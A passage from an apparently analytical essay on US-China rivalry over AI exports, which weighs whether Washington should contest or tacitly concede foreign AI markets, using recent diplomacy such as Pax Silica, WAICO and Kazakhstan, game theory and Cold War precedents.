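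Selling chips also does not by itself win users for American models. In the imaginary Sorania, Nvidia sold the chips, but the civil servants use a Chinese model every day, and local programmers may be adapting their tools to it.

The full-stack requirement is a partial answer. A buyer who takes the package at least starts with an American model, but can download another one later. In the programme's second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, companies can apply for support for single deals without offering the whole stack. That should make it easier to close sales, but it also lets a chip company go back to selling only chips. To keep users, American developers would need models that foreign governments prefer on price and quality and can run on their own machines. The Action Plan reflected part of this need when it encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models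 because these could become global standards.

American export controls also work against the programme in some places. On the day Commerce named the 33 consortia, it also issued a rule tightening restrictions on the sale of AI chips to data centres abroad run by third parties. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts such sales in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Washington has security reasons for this, chiefly the fear that Chinese companies will get the computing power. But a data-centre operator that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. The controls therefore leave some markets to China, even if Washington wants American systems everywhere.

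### Pressure on buyers

Washington has also tried to discourage customers from buying Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Taken literally, the guidance meant a Malaysian company could break American law by running an Ascend chip, bought from a Chinese seller, in a data centre in Malaysia.

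American law requires a licence for certain advanced chips designed with American software or made with American machinery, even abroad. The Commerce Department presumed that Huawei's chips fell into this category and that no one had obtained the licence. Under General Prohibition Ten, anyone who knowingly buys, finances, services or uses an item involved in such a violation may also commit a violation.

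The department soon reworded its announcement, dropping "anywhere in the world" and alerting companies to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. The change affected the tone more than the scope, because the guidance still named three Ascend chips and warned that using them without permission could lead to penalties. Beijing responded that anyone who helped to enforce the American measures could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A data-centre operator in a third country now faced legal risks from both governments.

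Malaysia may show how such pressure works. Within a week of the announcement, a deputy minister said the country would run a national AI project on Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later without explanation. American pressure is an obvious possible reason, but the episode does not prove it.

Washington can do much less about models. Nobody needs an American licence to download a Chinese open-weight model, so the State Department has relied on persuasion. In June 2025 a senior department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. In April 2026, according to Reuters, the department instructed its diplomats around the world to warn foreign governments about Chinese models distilled from American ones. Such warnings may keep a Chinese model out of a defence ministry, but they are less likely to deter a university or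 start-up that wants something free and good enough. A complaint about stolen American technology also gives a foreign buyer no particular reason to pay more for an American model.

### The letter to 35 governments

In August 2026 the State Department was preparing to go further by warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not stay in the American-led coalition if they also joined China's, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote in a draft letter, and it urged them to "choose deliberately". The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

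It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. But the policy does not depend on the letter, because the department has publicly ruled out trusted partnership for countries "substantively engaging" with a rival project.

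Kazakhstan prompted the draft. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and was the only country known to be in both. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Pax Silica* that Kazakhstan's minerals make the case awkward. The United States wants them in order to depend less on China, which has already withheld critical minerals in the tariff war. Expelling Kazakhstan would damage the American supply chain and leave the country in only the Chinese organisation. If Washington did nothing, the other 34 governments would learn that they could belong to both after all.

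The main objection to ultimatums is that many governments hedge by dealing with both powers so as not to depend on either. They value American technology partly because it gives them an alternative to China's, and a demand for exclusivity takes that benefit away. The United States would also be asking for a lot in return for very little. Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment projects, but countries that have signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have agreed to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision", and would lose little by giving those up.

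An ultimatum could still work on a government that badly wants advanced American chips and has no other source. It might also work better if China became a less generous supplier, and Reuters reported in the same story that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. A government that had relied on those models might then move closer to Washington, or it might just as easily decide that it had been right not to depend on a single supplier.

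### The San Francisco Declaration

The next text Washington obtained from its partners was much milder. Ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 at a retreat Helberg convened. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they intend to protect sensitive technology, including the materials and manufacturing knowledge behind it, especially where it could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They also intend to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. Five working groups will cover subjects such as supply chains and the adoption of AI in industry.

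The signatories did not name China or forbid one another to buy from it. They imposed no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted, and they did not say how they would carry out their promises. The funding is just as uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would come to $10 million for each of the 25 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica by August, although the department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to the fund.

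Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a response from the Chinese state press, argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and take customers away from the participants' own companies. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim about costs is plausible. A telecoms operator that excludes the cheapest bidder will normally pay more, and governments in poor countries will feel the difference most.

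Joining the American side can be unpopular for reasons that have nothing to do with China. The Philippines, a member of Pax Silica, has agreed to develop a large industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Tens of thousands of people have protested, and more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project. They fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Maxwell reports that the government estimates the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. To contest the Philippine market, American officials have to answer those objections as well as match Chinese prices.

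### Neglect and the risk of war

The most serious argument against accepting a Chinese sphere is that doing so could lead to the war it is supposed to prevent. *Spheres by Default* contains the fullest version of this argument.

On this account, a Chinese sphere in Southeast Asia begins with American neglect, without anyone in Washington deciding to hand over the region, so avoiding concessions is not enough to stop it. Trump's tariffs of April 2025 threw Asian economies into turmoil and let Beijing present itself as the reliable trading partner. His administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which left China as a leading source of aid and infrastructure money for the region. The war with Iran then drew American missile defences out of South Korea and marines out of Okinawa, and used up munitions that a defence of Taiwan would need. In a poll by Japan's foreign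 ministry, 65 per cent of respondents in Indonesia and 60 per cent in Malaysia saw China as an important future partner.

The danger of war arises when the United States makes a concession and later tries to reverse it. Suppose a president stops selling arms to Taiwan to calm relations with Beijing. He regards it as a small concession, but Beijing sees a distracted and depleted rival and puts more pressure on the island, which threatens America's supply of chips. Then Congress, the next president or the same one decides this has gone too far. By now Beijing believes the United States has conceded Taiwan, and the United States must either accept Chinese control over the island's economy or fight its way back in.

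This is a strong argument against vague acceptance. It applies especially to a tacit sphere, because one government can easily believe in a concession that the other never thought it had made. O'Rourke and Shifrinson could reply that clear recognition would remove the misunderstanding. But a president cannot bind his successors to a policy that many Americans would find shameful, and a new administration might begin by repudiating an explicit American concession on Taiwan.

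Like the case for recognition, the argument is much weaker for AI markets far from China. If Washington tolerated Huawei in Kenya for ten years and then changed its mind, the result might be a bitter trade dispute, but neither country would have to use military force to regain its position there. The danger is greater in countries that host American forces, and in any concession that gave Beijing a hold over Taiwanese chips. *Spheres by Default* therefore gives Washington good reason to be careful in East Asia, but little reason to contest every cloud contract in the world.

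### Sullivan's version

Support for contesting the world's AI markets extends beyond Republicans. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wants American technology to be "the prevailing model" of the global digital economy (*The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan 2026). He argues that China's exports, which often combine networks, cloud services, surveillance systems and cheap finance, favour censorship and state control by default. He wants the United States to respond with financing, technical assistance and partnerships with American companies, particularly in regions where China already offers such packages.

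Much of this resembles the Action Plan, but Sullivan differs over how to win. He thinks the Trump administration has weakened the alliances that a common stack would need and is stepping away from the bodies that write technical standards. He regards safety testing as a selling point, because governments and companies adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. Trump has let Nvidia sell its H200 processors in China, but Sullivan would keep strict controls on the most advanced chips and describes relaxing them as voluntarily surrendering a decisive advantage.

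He also wants competition to leave room for agreements with Beijing. He thinks a stronger technological position would give Washington more leverage to negotiate limits on shared dangers, and he cites the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He admits there is no formula for the right balance between competition and cooperation.

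Sullivan argues against leaving a whole industry to China, though he does not discuss leaving particular countries to Chinese AI. He is responding to some people's argument that Americans should let China subsidise solar panels, batteries and electric cars for the rest of the world and enjoy the low prices. He says that the energy transition has barely started, so conceding now would be "wildly premature", and that the United States would exchange its old dependence on foreign oil for a new dependence. The same argument applies fairly well to AI services, which many governments are only beginning to buy, but less well to mobile networks, where Huawei won many of the contracts years ago.

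## The case against any division

Some critics reject both courses. They may want American and Chinese technology to stay connected, or doubt that the countries to be divided would cooperate or that Beijing would keep its side of a bargain.

### Connection instead of separation

Jake Werner, who directs the Quincy Institute's East Asia programme, told Responsible Statecraft that dividing the world into areas of "great power predation" could not be a basis for peace. He thinks conflict has grown over the past decade because the global system has become more zero-sum, not because the powers depend on each other. He argues that spheres would add to the pressure, because each power would go after pieces of the other's sphere. He would prefer a deal in which the United States and China drew new benefits from their connections, and he thinks China is strong enough to ensure that it also benefits.

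Werner does not discuss AI, but his reasoning applies to it fairly easily. Suppose Chinese cloud companies could not sell in Latin America and American ones could not sell in Southeast Asia. A company that had run out of room to grow in its own region would have to break into its rival's, and its government would have a reason to help. If both could bid everywhere, losing a contract in Brazil would matter less, because another would come up in Vietnam. This objection to closed spheres has much less force against open ones, where the rival can already bid.

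Trade has its own dangers, since a country can use a trading partner's dependence against it. China's export controls on rare earths in October 2025 hurt because so many foreign factories relied on Chinese refineries. But the controls also led the Trump administration to negotiate, and two countries that didn't trade would have had less to negotiate about.

Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, make a more formal case for cooperation in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They argue that a race is a contest for something that is rivalrous (one side's use leaves less for the other) and that neither side can easily keep from the other. AI models are nearly the reverse. OpenAI was able to shut out Chinese users, and a person who downloads a DeepSeek model leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

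They think that AI is closer to a "stag hunt", named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is worth more than a rabbit, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a rabbit gets nothing. The table shows the game with illustrative numbers, since Babic and Wong do not supply any. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

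| | China cooperates | China goes its own way |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States goes its own way** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. If both cooperate, each gets 4 and would drop to 3 by leaving. If both go their own way, each gets 3 and would drop to 0 by trying to cooperate alone. Both countries prefer mutual cooperation, but they can remain stuck going their own way for a long time.

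Which outcome they reach depends on how much they trust each other. If Washington puts the chance that China will cooperate at *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, while going alone is worth 3 for certain. Washington should therefore cooperate only if *p* is above three quarters. Babic and Wong want international institutions that monitor and settle disputes, which could make each side more confident that the other will cooperate.

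A tacit division of markets would resemble the outcome in which both hunters settle for rabbits. A supporter could accept the whole model and still argue that a dependable 3 is better than a gamble on 4, especially while relations are bad.

The model also depends on a payoff that many people in Washington would dispute. Suppose a country that goes alone while the other cooperates gets 5 instead of 3, because it can exploit its partner's openness. Each country then does better by going alone whatever the other does, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone does not solve. An American official who expects China's armed forces to benefit from Nvidia's processors probably sees chip sales this way.

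The game that applies depends on what the two countries are cooperating over. Babic and Wong's "stag" is partly the prevention of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Neither country gains from a mistaken war, so the stag hunt describes that problem reasonably well. It describes the market for data centres poorly, because only one company gets the contract to build a particular ministry's servers, even though any number of ministries can use the same AI model.

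### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

Any division would also have to deal with the governments being assigned to each side, and Kazakhstan's has gone furthest in declining to choose one. The country has about 21 million people and borders both Russia and China. Its diplomats have long practised a foreign policy they call "multi-vector", keeping useful relations with competing powers without joining any one bloc.

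Kazakhstan's AI systems came from both the United States and China before it joined either coalition. Allen Alekeyev writes in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) that the government launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, while teachers across the country use generative AI through OpenAI licences. Kazakhstan also has a supercomputer, a dedicated ministry and Central Asia's first AI law.

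In mid-June 2026 Kazakhstan signed accords worth up to $10 billion with Firebird, a start-up that Nvidia backs, to build AI data centres (Stan, 2026, *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird*). News reports often call this an Nvidia deal. On 25 June Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who went to Washington to join, was in Shanghai three weeks later for the founding of WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke there the next day and said that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence", according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

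China was investing as well. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion, the Associated Press reported, and Xi and Tokayev met in July to expand their cooperation under the Belt and Road programme. That figure can't be compared with the American $10 billion to show who is ahead, because it covers a single year's investment, while the $10 billion is the most a project may eventually cost. The first building at the planned campus, Data Center Valley, should open in June 2027 with 50 megawatts of capacity, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley*. The government hopes to reach as much as 1,000 megawatts.

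Kazakhstan can resist pressure partly because of the minerals it sells. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, more than any country except Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and a local mining group plans to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips.

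Alekeyev offers a further reason for belonging to both. He draws on the political economist Susan Strange, who described structural power as the capacity to set the frameworks within which other states and companies operate. Kazakhstan cannot change who makes the best chips or models, but a country of its size may have some influence over the rules for AI and the institutions that will apply them, which are still taking shape. In practice, the government needs the help of American companies even if it speaks warmly of Beijing, because Kazakhstan's AI law requires the owners of AI systems to label synthetic content and most of the popular systems are American-owned.

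Tokayev told Xinhua in September that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with Beijing's, The Times of Central Asia reported. Washington had by then drafted its August letter on incompatible memberships, but there was no public evidence that it had formally asked Kazakhstan to choose. As of early November, Kazakhstan had not commented publicly on the letter and was still working with both sides.

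Kazakhstan has shown that a country can join both coalitions, but not yet that it can stay in both under real pressure. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was in a "very precarious spot". The processors for Data Center Valley give Washington leverage that it has barely used. That leverage is probably greatest now, before the processors arrive, because Washington could use export controls to block them.

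### Indonesia and the other buyers

Indonesia has nickel and copper to bargain with and a much larger population, but it has joined only WAICO, which it helped found, and not Pax Silica. *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (Indra and Tasyarani, 2026) reported that the government still insists it will work with both powers. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of the National Economic Council, said that Indonesia should be able to be "part of both" and to choose the best system.

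Washington has some say over that choice. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reports that a recent trade agreement requires Jakarta to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could harm American interests. Analysts in the article warned that Indonesia could lose access to American models if it joined WAICO. But the requirement to consult does not give Washington a veto. Malaysia also joined WAICO, even though it had accepted a stricter agreement that let Washington review foreign deals over Malaysian critical minerals and infrastructure.

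Sarang Shidore, who runs the Quincy Institute's Global South programme, predicted in the Responsible Statecraft symposium that any attempt to carve up Asia would meet "an intense nationalist response" in South and Southeast Asia. Much of the Global South is richer and more autonomous than it was when great powers last made such divisions. He argues that India, Indonesia and Vietnam cannot reorder the international system, but can make it very hard for the United States or China to dominate their neighbourhoods.

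Shidore means a territorial understanding negotiated in private. A tacit division of AI markets might provoke less anger because it would be less visible. If American lenders stopped subsidising bids against Huawei in Vietnam, no Vietnamese politician could point to a treaty or a map. The ministry would have fewer offers and might pay more, which could draw complaints but probably not street protests. Resistance is more likely when a government has to give something up, for instance if it can no longer buy American chips because Washington has assigned it to China's sphere.

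The United States and China also cannot divide a market between them if other countries are selling in it, because governments that dislike both powers' terms can look elsewhere. India and the Gulf states, like China, are expanding what they offer to the Global South. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees this as giving countries in the Global South new choices and challenging American leadership.

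The new suppliers may still depend on American and Chinese technology. Humain, a Saudi AI company, unveiled a platform in September built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for the chips to expand its computing. An African government that bought from Humain would have a Saudi contract and support line, but its system could depend on an American processor and a Chinese developer's next release. The extra supplier would still help, because it could replace one of those parts without the government having to change its own contract. France's Mistral is more independent in models, and the Associated Press reported in October that its newest one outperformed some advanced Chinese models.

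In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) are much less hopeful about such alternatives. They calculate that the United States and China employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and control 90 per cent of its computing power. Other countries, even France, India and the United Kingdom, depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing for access to the best systems, and they will face job losses and AI-assisted crime whether or not they have that access.

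They describe three ways to respond:

- Bandwagoning means allying closely with one power. The United Kingdom has done this with the United States, which reportedly suspended a technology deal with it in December 2025 over British food safety standards.
- Hedging means getting the two powers to compete for a country's custom, as Malaysia does. It gives cheap and stable access while markets are open and systems work together, but a country could lose that access if the world divides into blocs.
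- Sovereignty means building advanced models at home. It costs a great deal, and a country that spends too little may be left with a model that nobody prefers.

A division into closed spheres would therefore rule out the strategy that much of Southeast Asia has chosen. Winter-Levy and Leicht still want Washington to compete, but by making bandwagoning attractive. It would promise lasting access and give up aggressive attempts to use that access as leverage. Their position is closer to Sullivan's version of contesting than to Werner's case for connection.

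In describing dependence, they write that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled" because every query needs live access to a foreign company's machines. That is true of a foreign cloud service. But if both powers cut off a ministry that had already downloaded an open-weight model, the ministry's AI would lose quality gradually, over several years.

### Would Beijing take part?

Even if every buyer accepted the sphere it was placed in, a division would need some restraint from China. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubts that China would be content with a region. In Brookings' *Redrawing global boundaries*, he argues that Xi sees China as a global power and does not think it must dominate Asia before it can lead elsewhere. China's neighbours would not submit in any case. Of the 14, four have nuclear weapons, and none seems willing to give up an independent foreign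 policy.

Aaron Glasserman reaches a similar conclusion from China's conduct in Foreign Policy's *No, China Doesn’t Want Spheres of Influence* (2026). He writes that Afghanistan is weak, rich in minerals and important to Chinese domestic security, but Beijing was content for years to let American troops fight terrorism there. When the United States made gains in Vietnam, China improved its own offer to Hanoi rather than punishing the Vietnamese. Beijing publicly protests Thailand's military cooperation with Washington but quietly benefits from the stability it brings. Glasserman excludes Taiwan and the disputed seas from his argument because China treats them as questions of sovereignty. Elsewhere, he thinks China might take a sphere of influence "for free" but will not make sacrifices to get one.

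China does need customers, because it makes far more than its own people buy. Glasserman uses this need to explain why China imposed rare-earth controls in October 2025. Shortly before, the US Commerce Department had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and the Dutch government had seized control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. On this reading, Beijing believed that Washington was recruiting third countries to shut Chinese firms out, and it retaliated even though this badly damaged its reputation as a defender of free trade. If it is right, closed spheres would provoke China, and so would a campaign to push Chinese AI out of every market.

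Patricia Kim, also at Brookings, thinks that Beijing would welcome a bargain if it were unannounced and favoured China. Chinese leaders have pressed Washington for years to respect their "core interests", meaning their positions on Taiwan and in the South and East China Seas. Latin America matters much less to them, so Beijing could accept American dominance there while giving up little, and expect tacit acceptance of Chinese primacy in its own neighbourhood in return. It would avoid the term "sphere of influence", which would embarrass a government that presents itself as a champion of the Global South. Kim warns against such a bargain because the United States would concede far more than it received.

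Kim and Glasserman both expect Beijing to accept an American concession and give little in return. They disagree about whether China would hold back anywhere, which may depend on what it would have to give up. China could leave military primacy in Latin America to the United States without closing any factories, but leaving the region's markets would be far more expensive. In the same Brookings discussion, William Galston puts Chinese investment in South America over two decades at about $223 billion and notes that a policy paper Beijing published in December showed no willingness to retreat.

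For AI, Kim's bargain would probably fail where it required Chinese companies to stop selling. A Chinese promise not to station missiles in Brazil would not restrict Alibaba's cloud business there. Miles Yu, another contributor, expects China to treat spheres as one-way permission to expand, and to discard them once they stop restraining the Americans and start getting in China's way. That judgement is harsher than Glasserman's evidence from Vietnam and Thailand supports. Still, a strategist who recommends dividing AI markets needs to name one that Beijing would leave, and none of these writers does.

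### What an open sphere would leave

Those who favour accommodation have a good reply to much of this, which is that a sphere of influence can be open and still allow hedging. O'Rourke and Shifrinson expect a leading power to tolerate its rival's trade, and Paul Heer describes the American and Chinese spheres in Asia as already overlapping. On these terms, Kazakhstan could keep Firebird's data centres, its Chinese partner and both memberships. Chinese companies would keep their customers, and the two economies would stay as connected as Werner wants.

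The reply succeeds by giving up much of what made spheres attractive. Clear lines were supposed to prevent miscalculation, but a market where both powers sell everything has none. Washington would also get nothing from Beijing in exchange. The arrangement becomes mostly a change in American behaviour. Washington would stop punishing or threatening countries for using a Huawei network or joining WAICO, and would let some Chinese bids go unanswered, while American companies went on selling wherever they could. If Chinese suppliers became predominant in some country and Washington did not contest it, one could call that a tacit sphere, though few of the governments concerned would welcome the term.

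The policy would still need a limit, because an open sphere can become exclusive. Beijing might make a loan conditional on keeping American cloud companies out, or a network supplier might make its equipment work badly with other companies' products. Washington could oppose such exclusion while tolerating a Chinese presence that left room for others. Officials would check whether Indonesia, for example, could still buy American servers, rather than whether it had bought Chinese ones, and they would look for evidence in tender documents and loan contracts.

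Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the State Department's current position that engaging with a rival project can itself disqualify a partner. Singapore may force Washington to decide the matter sooner than Kazakhstan does. It is a founding member of Pax Silica, Anthropic is opening an office there, and its government says it is considering whether to join WAICO. If Singapore joins, Washington will have to expel a founding member of Pax Silica or accept that a trusted country can belong to both.

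## Whether unspoken divisions have held before

In a tacit division, Washington and Beijing would each have to guess where the other meant to stop, and both would have to guess the same place. Neither could state its terms to the other, as Washington can when it writes to Singapore to explain which memberships it will accept. Rivals have maintained such divisions before, most famously in Cold War Europe, but under conditions that AI markets mostly lack.

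### Settling a boundary without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described "tacit bargaining", in which the parties cannot or will not communicate fully, or would not trust what they heard. They can still reach an understanding if they find a focal point, a solution so conspicuous that each expects the other to expect it.

In one of his puzzles, people looked at a map and imagined commanding one of two opposing forces. Each commander wants as much land as possible but also wants to avoid a fight, and neither can contact the other. Each chooses a line and sends his troops to it. They avoid a fight only if they choose practically the same line. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and they also end up fighting if the lines leave a noticeable gap, because that position is unstable.

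The map had several roads but only one river. More than six in ten players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The rest drew theirs in different places, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have kept the peace. A road might have made as good a boundary, but a player who chose one could not know which road his opponent would choose.

The division need not be fair. Suppose the river leaves one commander with a third of the farmland. He would prefer a line five miles past it, but his opponent expects him to stop at the river and will send troops up to the other bank. He accepts the smaller share because he has no way to propose a different line.

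The result also shows how unreliable a first attempt can be. If a little over six in ten players on each side choose the river, both members of a random pair choose it only about four times in ten, and nearly all the other pairs fight. Unlike Schelling's players, governments can try something small and watch the response. Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side risks much before the other has shown good faith.

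Schelling concluded that a tacit agreement needs terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War largely kept to a rule of "no gas". Compromises such as allowing gas only for defenders or only against soldiers would have raised questions that enemies could not settle without talking. In Korea, the United States used no atomic weapons. A rule allowing small ones would have been much harder to keep, because there was no obvious line between small and large.

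*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) uses a simple game to show why rivals respect a line once they both recognise it. Two players want the same asset, and each can claim it or defer. A player who claims it alone gets its value, *V*. If both claim it, they fight and each loses *c*. The table uses Myerson's example of *V* = 99 and *c* = 1, with player 1's payoff first.

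| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

If both believe that the asset belongs to player 1, player 2 should defer, because he would lose 1 by claiming it and gain nothing. The same holds in reverse if both believe it belongs to player 2. If they share no belief, there is a third equilibrium in which each claims at random with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*), here 99 per cent. They then almost always fight, and on average they gain nothing. But if the asset is worth 1 and each would lose 99 in a fight, the probability that each player claims falls to 1 per cent. Nuclear powers therefore have good reason to be cautious even where they have not recognised a line.

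Competition for a contract is different because bidding against the expected winner can be profitable. Suppose everyone expects Huawei to win a network contract in Kenya that would bring the winner $100 million in profit. A competitor can prepare a bid for $5 million, with a one-in-four chance of winning. After subtracting the cost of the bid, it would gain $20 million on average, so it has no reason to defer to Huawei. A tacit division would hold only if governments kept their own companies from making profitable bids, or at least stopped helping them.

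### The rules the superpowers kept

Paul Keal's *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance* (1983) is one of the few books about how tacit understandings worked between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Beyond the Pejorative* (Hast, 2012) describes the book in detail. Keal thought such understandings grew out of what each power did, what it conspicuously did not do, and how the other responded.

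The division of Europe at first followed the positions of the armies in 1945. Western governments mostly stayed out of Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, where Soviet troops were, and the Soviet Union stayed out of Italy and Greece. In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist Soviet pressure. Keal read the speech as a promise to stop further Soviet expansion and as a sign of resignation about the countries that were already Communist. American officials kept condemning Soviet control of Eastern Europe but did nothing practical to end it.

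The historian John Lewis Gaddis made a list of the rules in "The Long Peace", a 1986 article about why the superpowers had never gone to war with each other. He identified five:

- Respect the other side's sphere of influence.
- Avoid direct military confrontation.
- Use nuclear weapons only as a last resort.
- Prefer a predictable anomaly to an unpredictable rationality. West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, and the American naval base at Guantánamo in Cuba made little sense on a map, but trying to tidy them up was dangerous.
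- Do not try to undermine the other side's leadership.

Gaddis saw this system as an unintended result of the superpowers' struggle, according to a later account in Foreign Affairs. Each side could still see much of what the other was building. Both had weapons that could destroy the other's reconnaissance satellites but let them pass overhead, according to an essay for E-International Relations that draws on Gaddis.

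Gaddis also thought it "probably fortunate" that the American and Soviet economies could do each other little harm. The United States and China can do each other's economies great harm, for example by restricting exports of chips and rare earths, so they have many more occasions to quarrel over where the line between their spheres lies.

The essay argues that nuclear weapons may not be needed to explain the long peace, because the United States and the Soviet Union had no disputed border and great powers have often gone decades without fighting. In a study it cites of disputes between 1816 and 1980, a quarter of those over adjoining territory led to war, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If distance explains much of the peace, then unspoken rules, like nuclear weapons, explain less of it.

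### Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Cuba

The clearest tests came when people inside the Soviet sphere tried to leave or change it. In 1956 Soviet troops put down a Hungarian revolt against the country's Soviet-backed government. The United States had long demanded freedom for Eastern Europe's "captive nations" in its propaganda, but President Eisenhower did not intervene. President Johnson did not intervene either when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to end the Prague Spring reforms. RealClearWorld's *Since When Does America Oppose Spheres of Influence?* (2022) treats both decisions as tacit recognition that these countries lay in Moscow's sphere.

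However, a government behaves the same way whether it respects a line or cannot cross it. Mazarr and Kofman (2018), in *Rediscovering Statecraft in a Changing Post-War Order*, write that the United States had no way to stop the Soviet Union in either case. Eisenhower might have held back only because he feared nuclear war. According to Hast, Keal took each power's inaction over the other's interventions as evidence of a tacit understanding, including Soviet inaction when American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965. But he also noted that the United States could have used its presence in Europe to challenge Soviet influence, while Moscow had no means of opposing American actions in Latin America.

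The Soviet Union did cross into the American sphere in Cuba. Fidel Castro took power there in January 1959 and grew closer to Moscow. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent nuclear missiles to the island, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Khrushchev removed the missiles, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and the Americans secretly agreed to withdraw their own missiles from Turkey.

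Kennedy and Khrushchev understood the existing rules differently. Khrushchev could reasonably ask why American missiles belonged on the Soviet Union's border if Soviet missiles did not belong near Florida. *Norms in Great Power Competition* argues that spheres change peacefully only if states have compatible expectations of what a sphere is and are willing to compromise. In 1962 the two governments had to negotiate those expectations in less than two weeks, under threat of nuclear war.

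The crisis left the United States and the Soviet Union with a clearer line than before. Cuba stayed Communist and allied to Moscow, so the United States no longer had an exclusive sphere in the Americas. But "no Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba" differed in kind from other possible limits, and American aircraft could check it. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Gaddis argued in later work that the crisis completed a set of rules that lasted more than twenty years. Kennedy called them "primitive rules of prudence", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kept Cold War Cold*.

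### Africa and Asia

The superpowers never settled on comparable lines across most of Africa and Asia. Latham writes that they mostly accepted each other's core spheres but contested countries outside them, sometimes vigorously. In Angola's civil war, the Soviet Union supplied weapons and Cuba sent troops to support one side, while the United States and South Africa helped its opponents.

Local governments could also change patrons. In 1977 the Soviet Union backed Ethiopia in its war with Somalia, which had been a Soviet ally, and Somalia turned to the United States. Indonesia accepted large amounts of Soviet aid, but in 1965 its army destroyed the Indonesian Communist Party in a campaign that killed about half a million people. Moscow lost its influence there without an American invasion. India dealt with both blocs without joining either.

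Some dividing lines in Asia were stable, but they followed unusually clear boundaries. Schelling noted that the Taiwan Strait could separate the Chinese Communists from the Nationalists because an attack across water is unmistakable. The fighting in Korea eventually settled near the 38th parallel, which had divided the country before the war.

Most of the AI markets that strategists propose to concede or contest are in regions that the Cold War superpowers never divided between them. Kenya and Indonesia are more like Somalia in 1977 than Hungary in 1956, because neither Washington nor Beijing has an army there to stop them from changing suppliers. The United States and China could compete in such places for decades without going to war with each other, as the superpowers did, but that would not amount to a division.

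### The agreement of 1944

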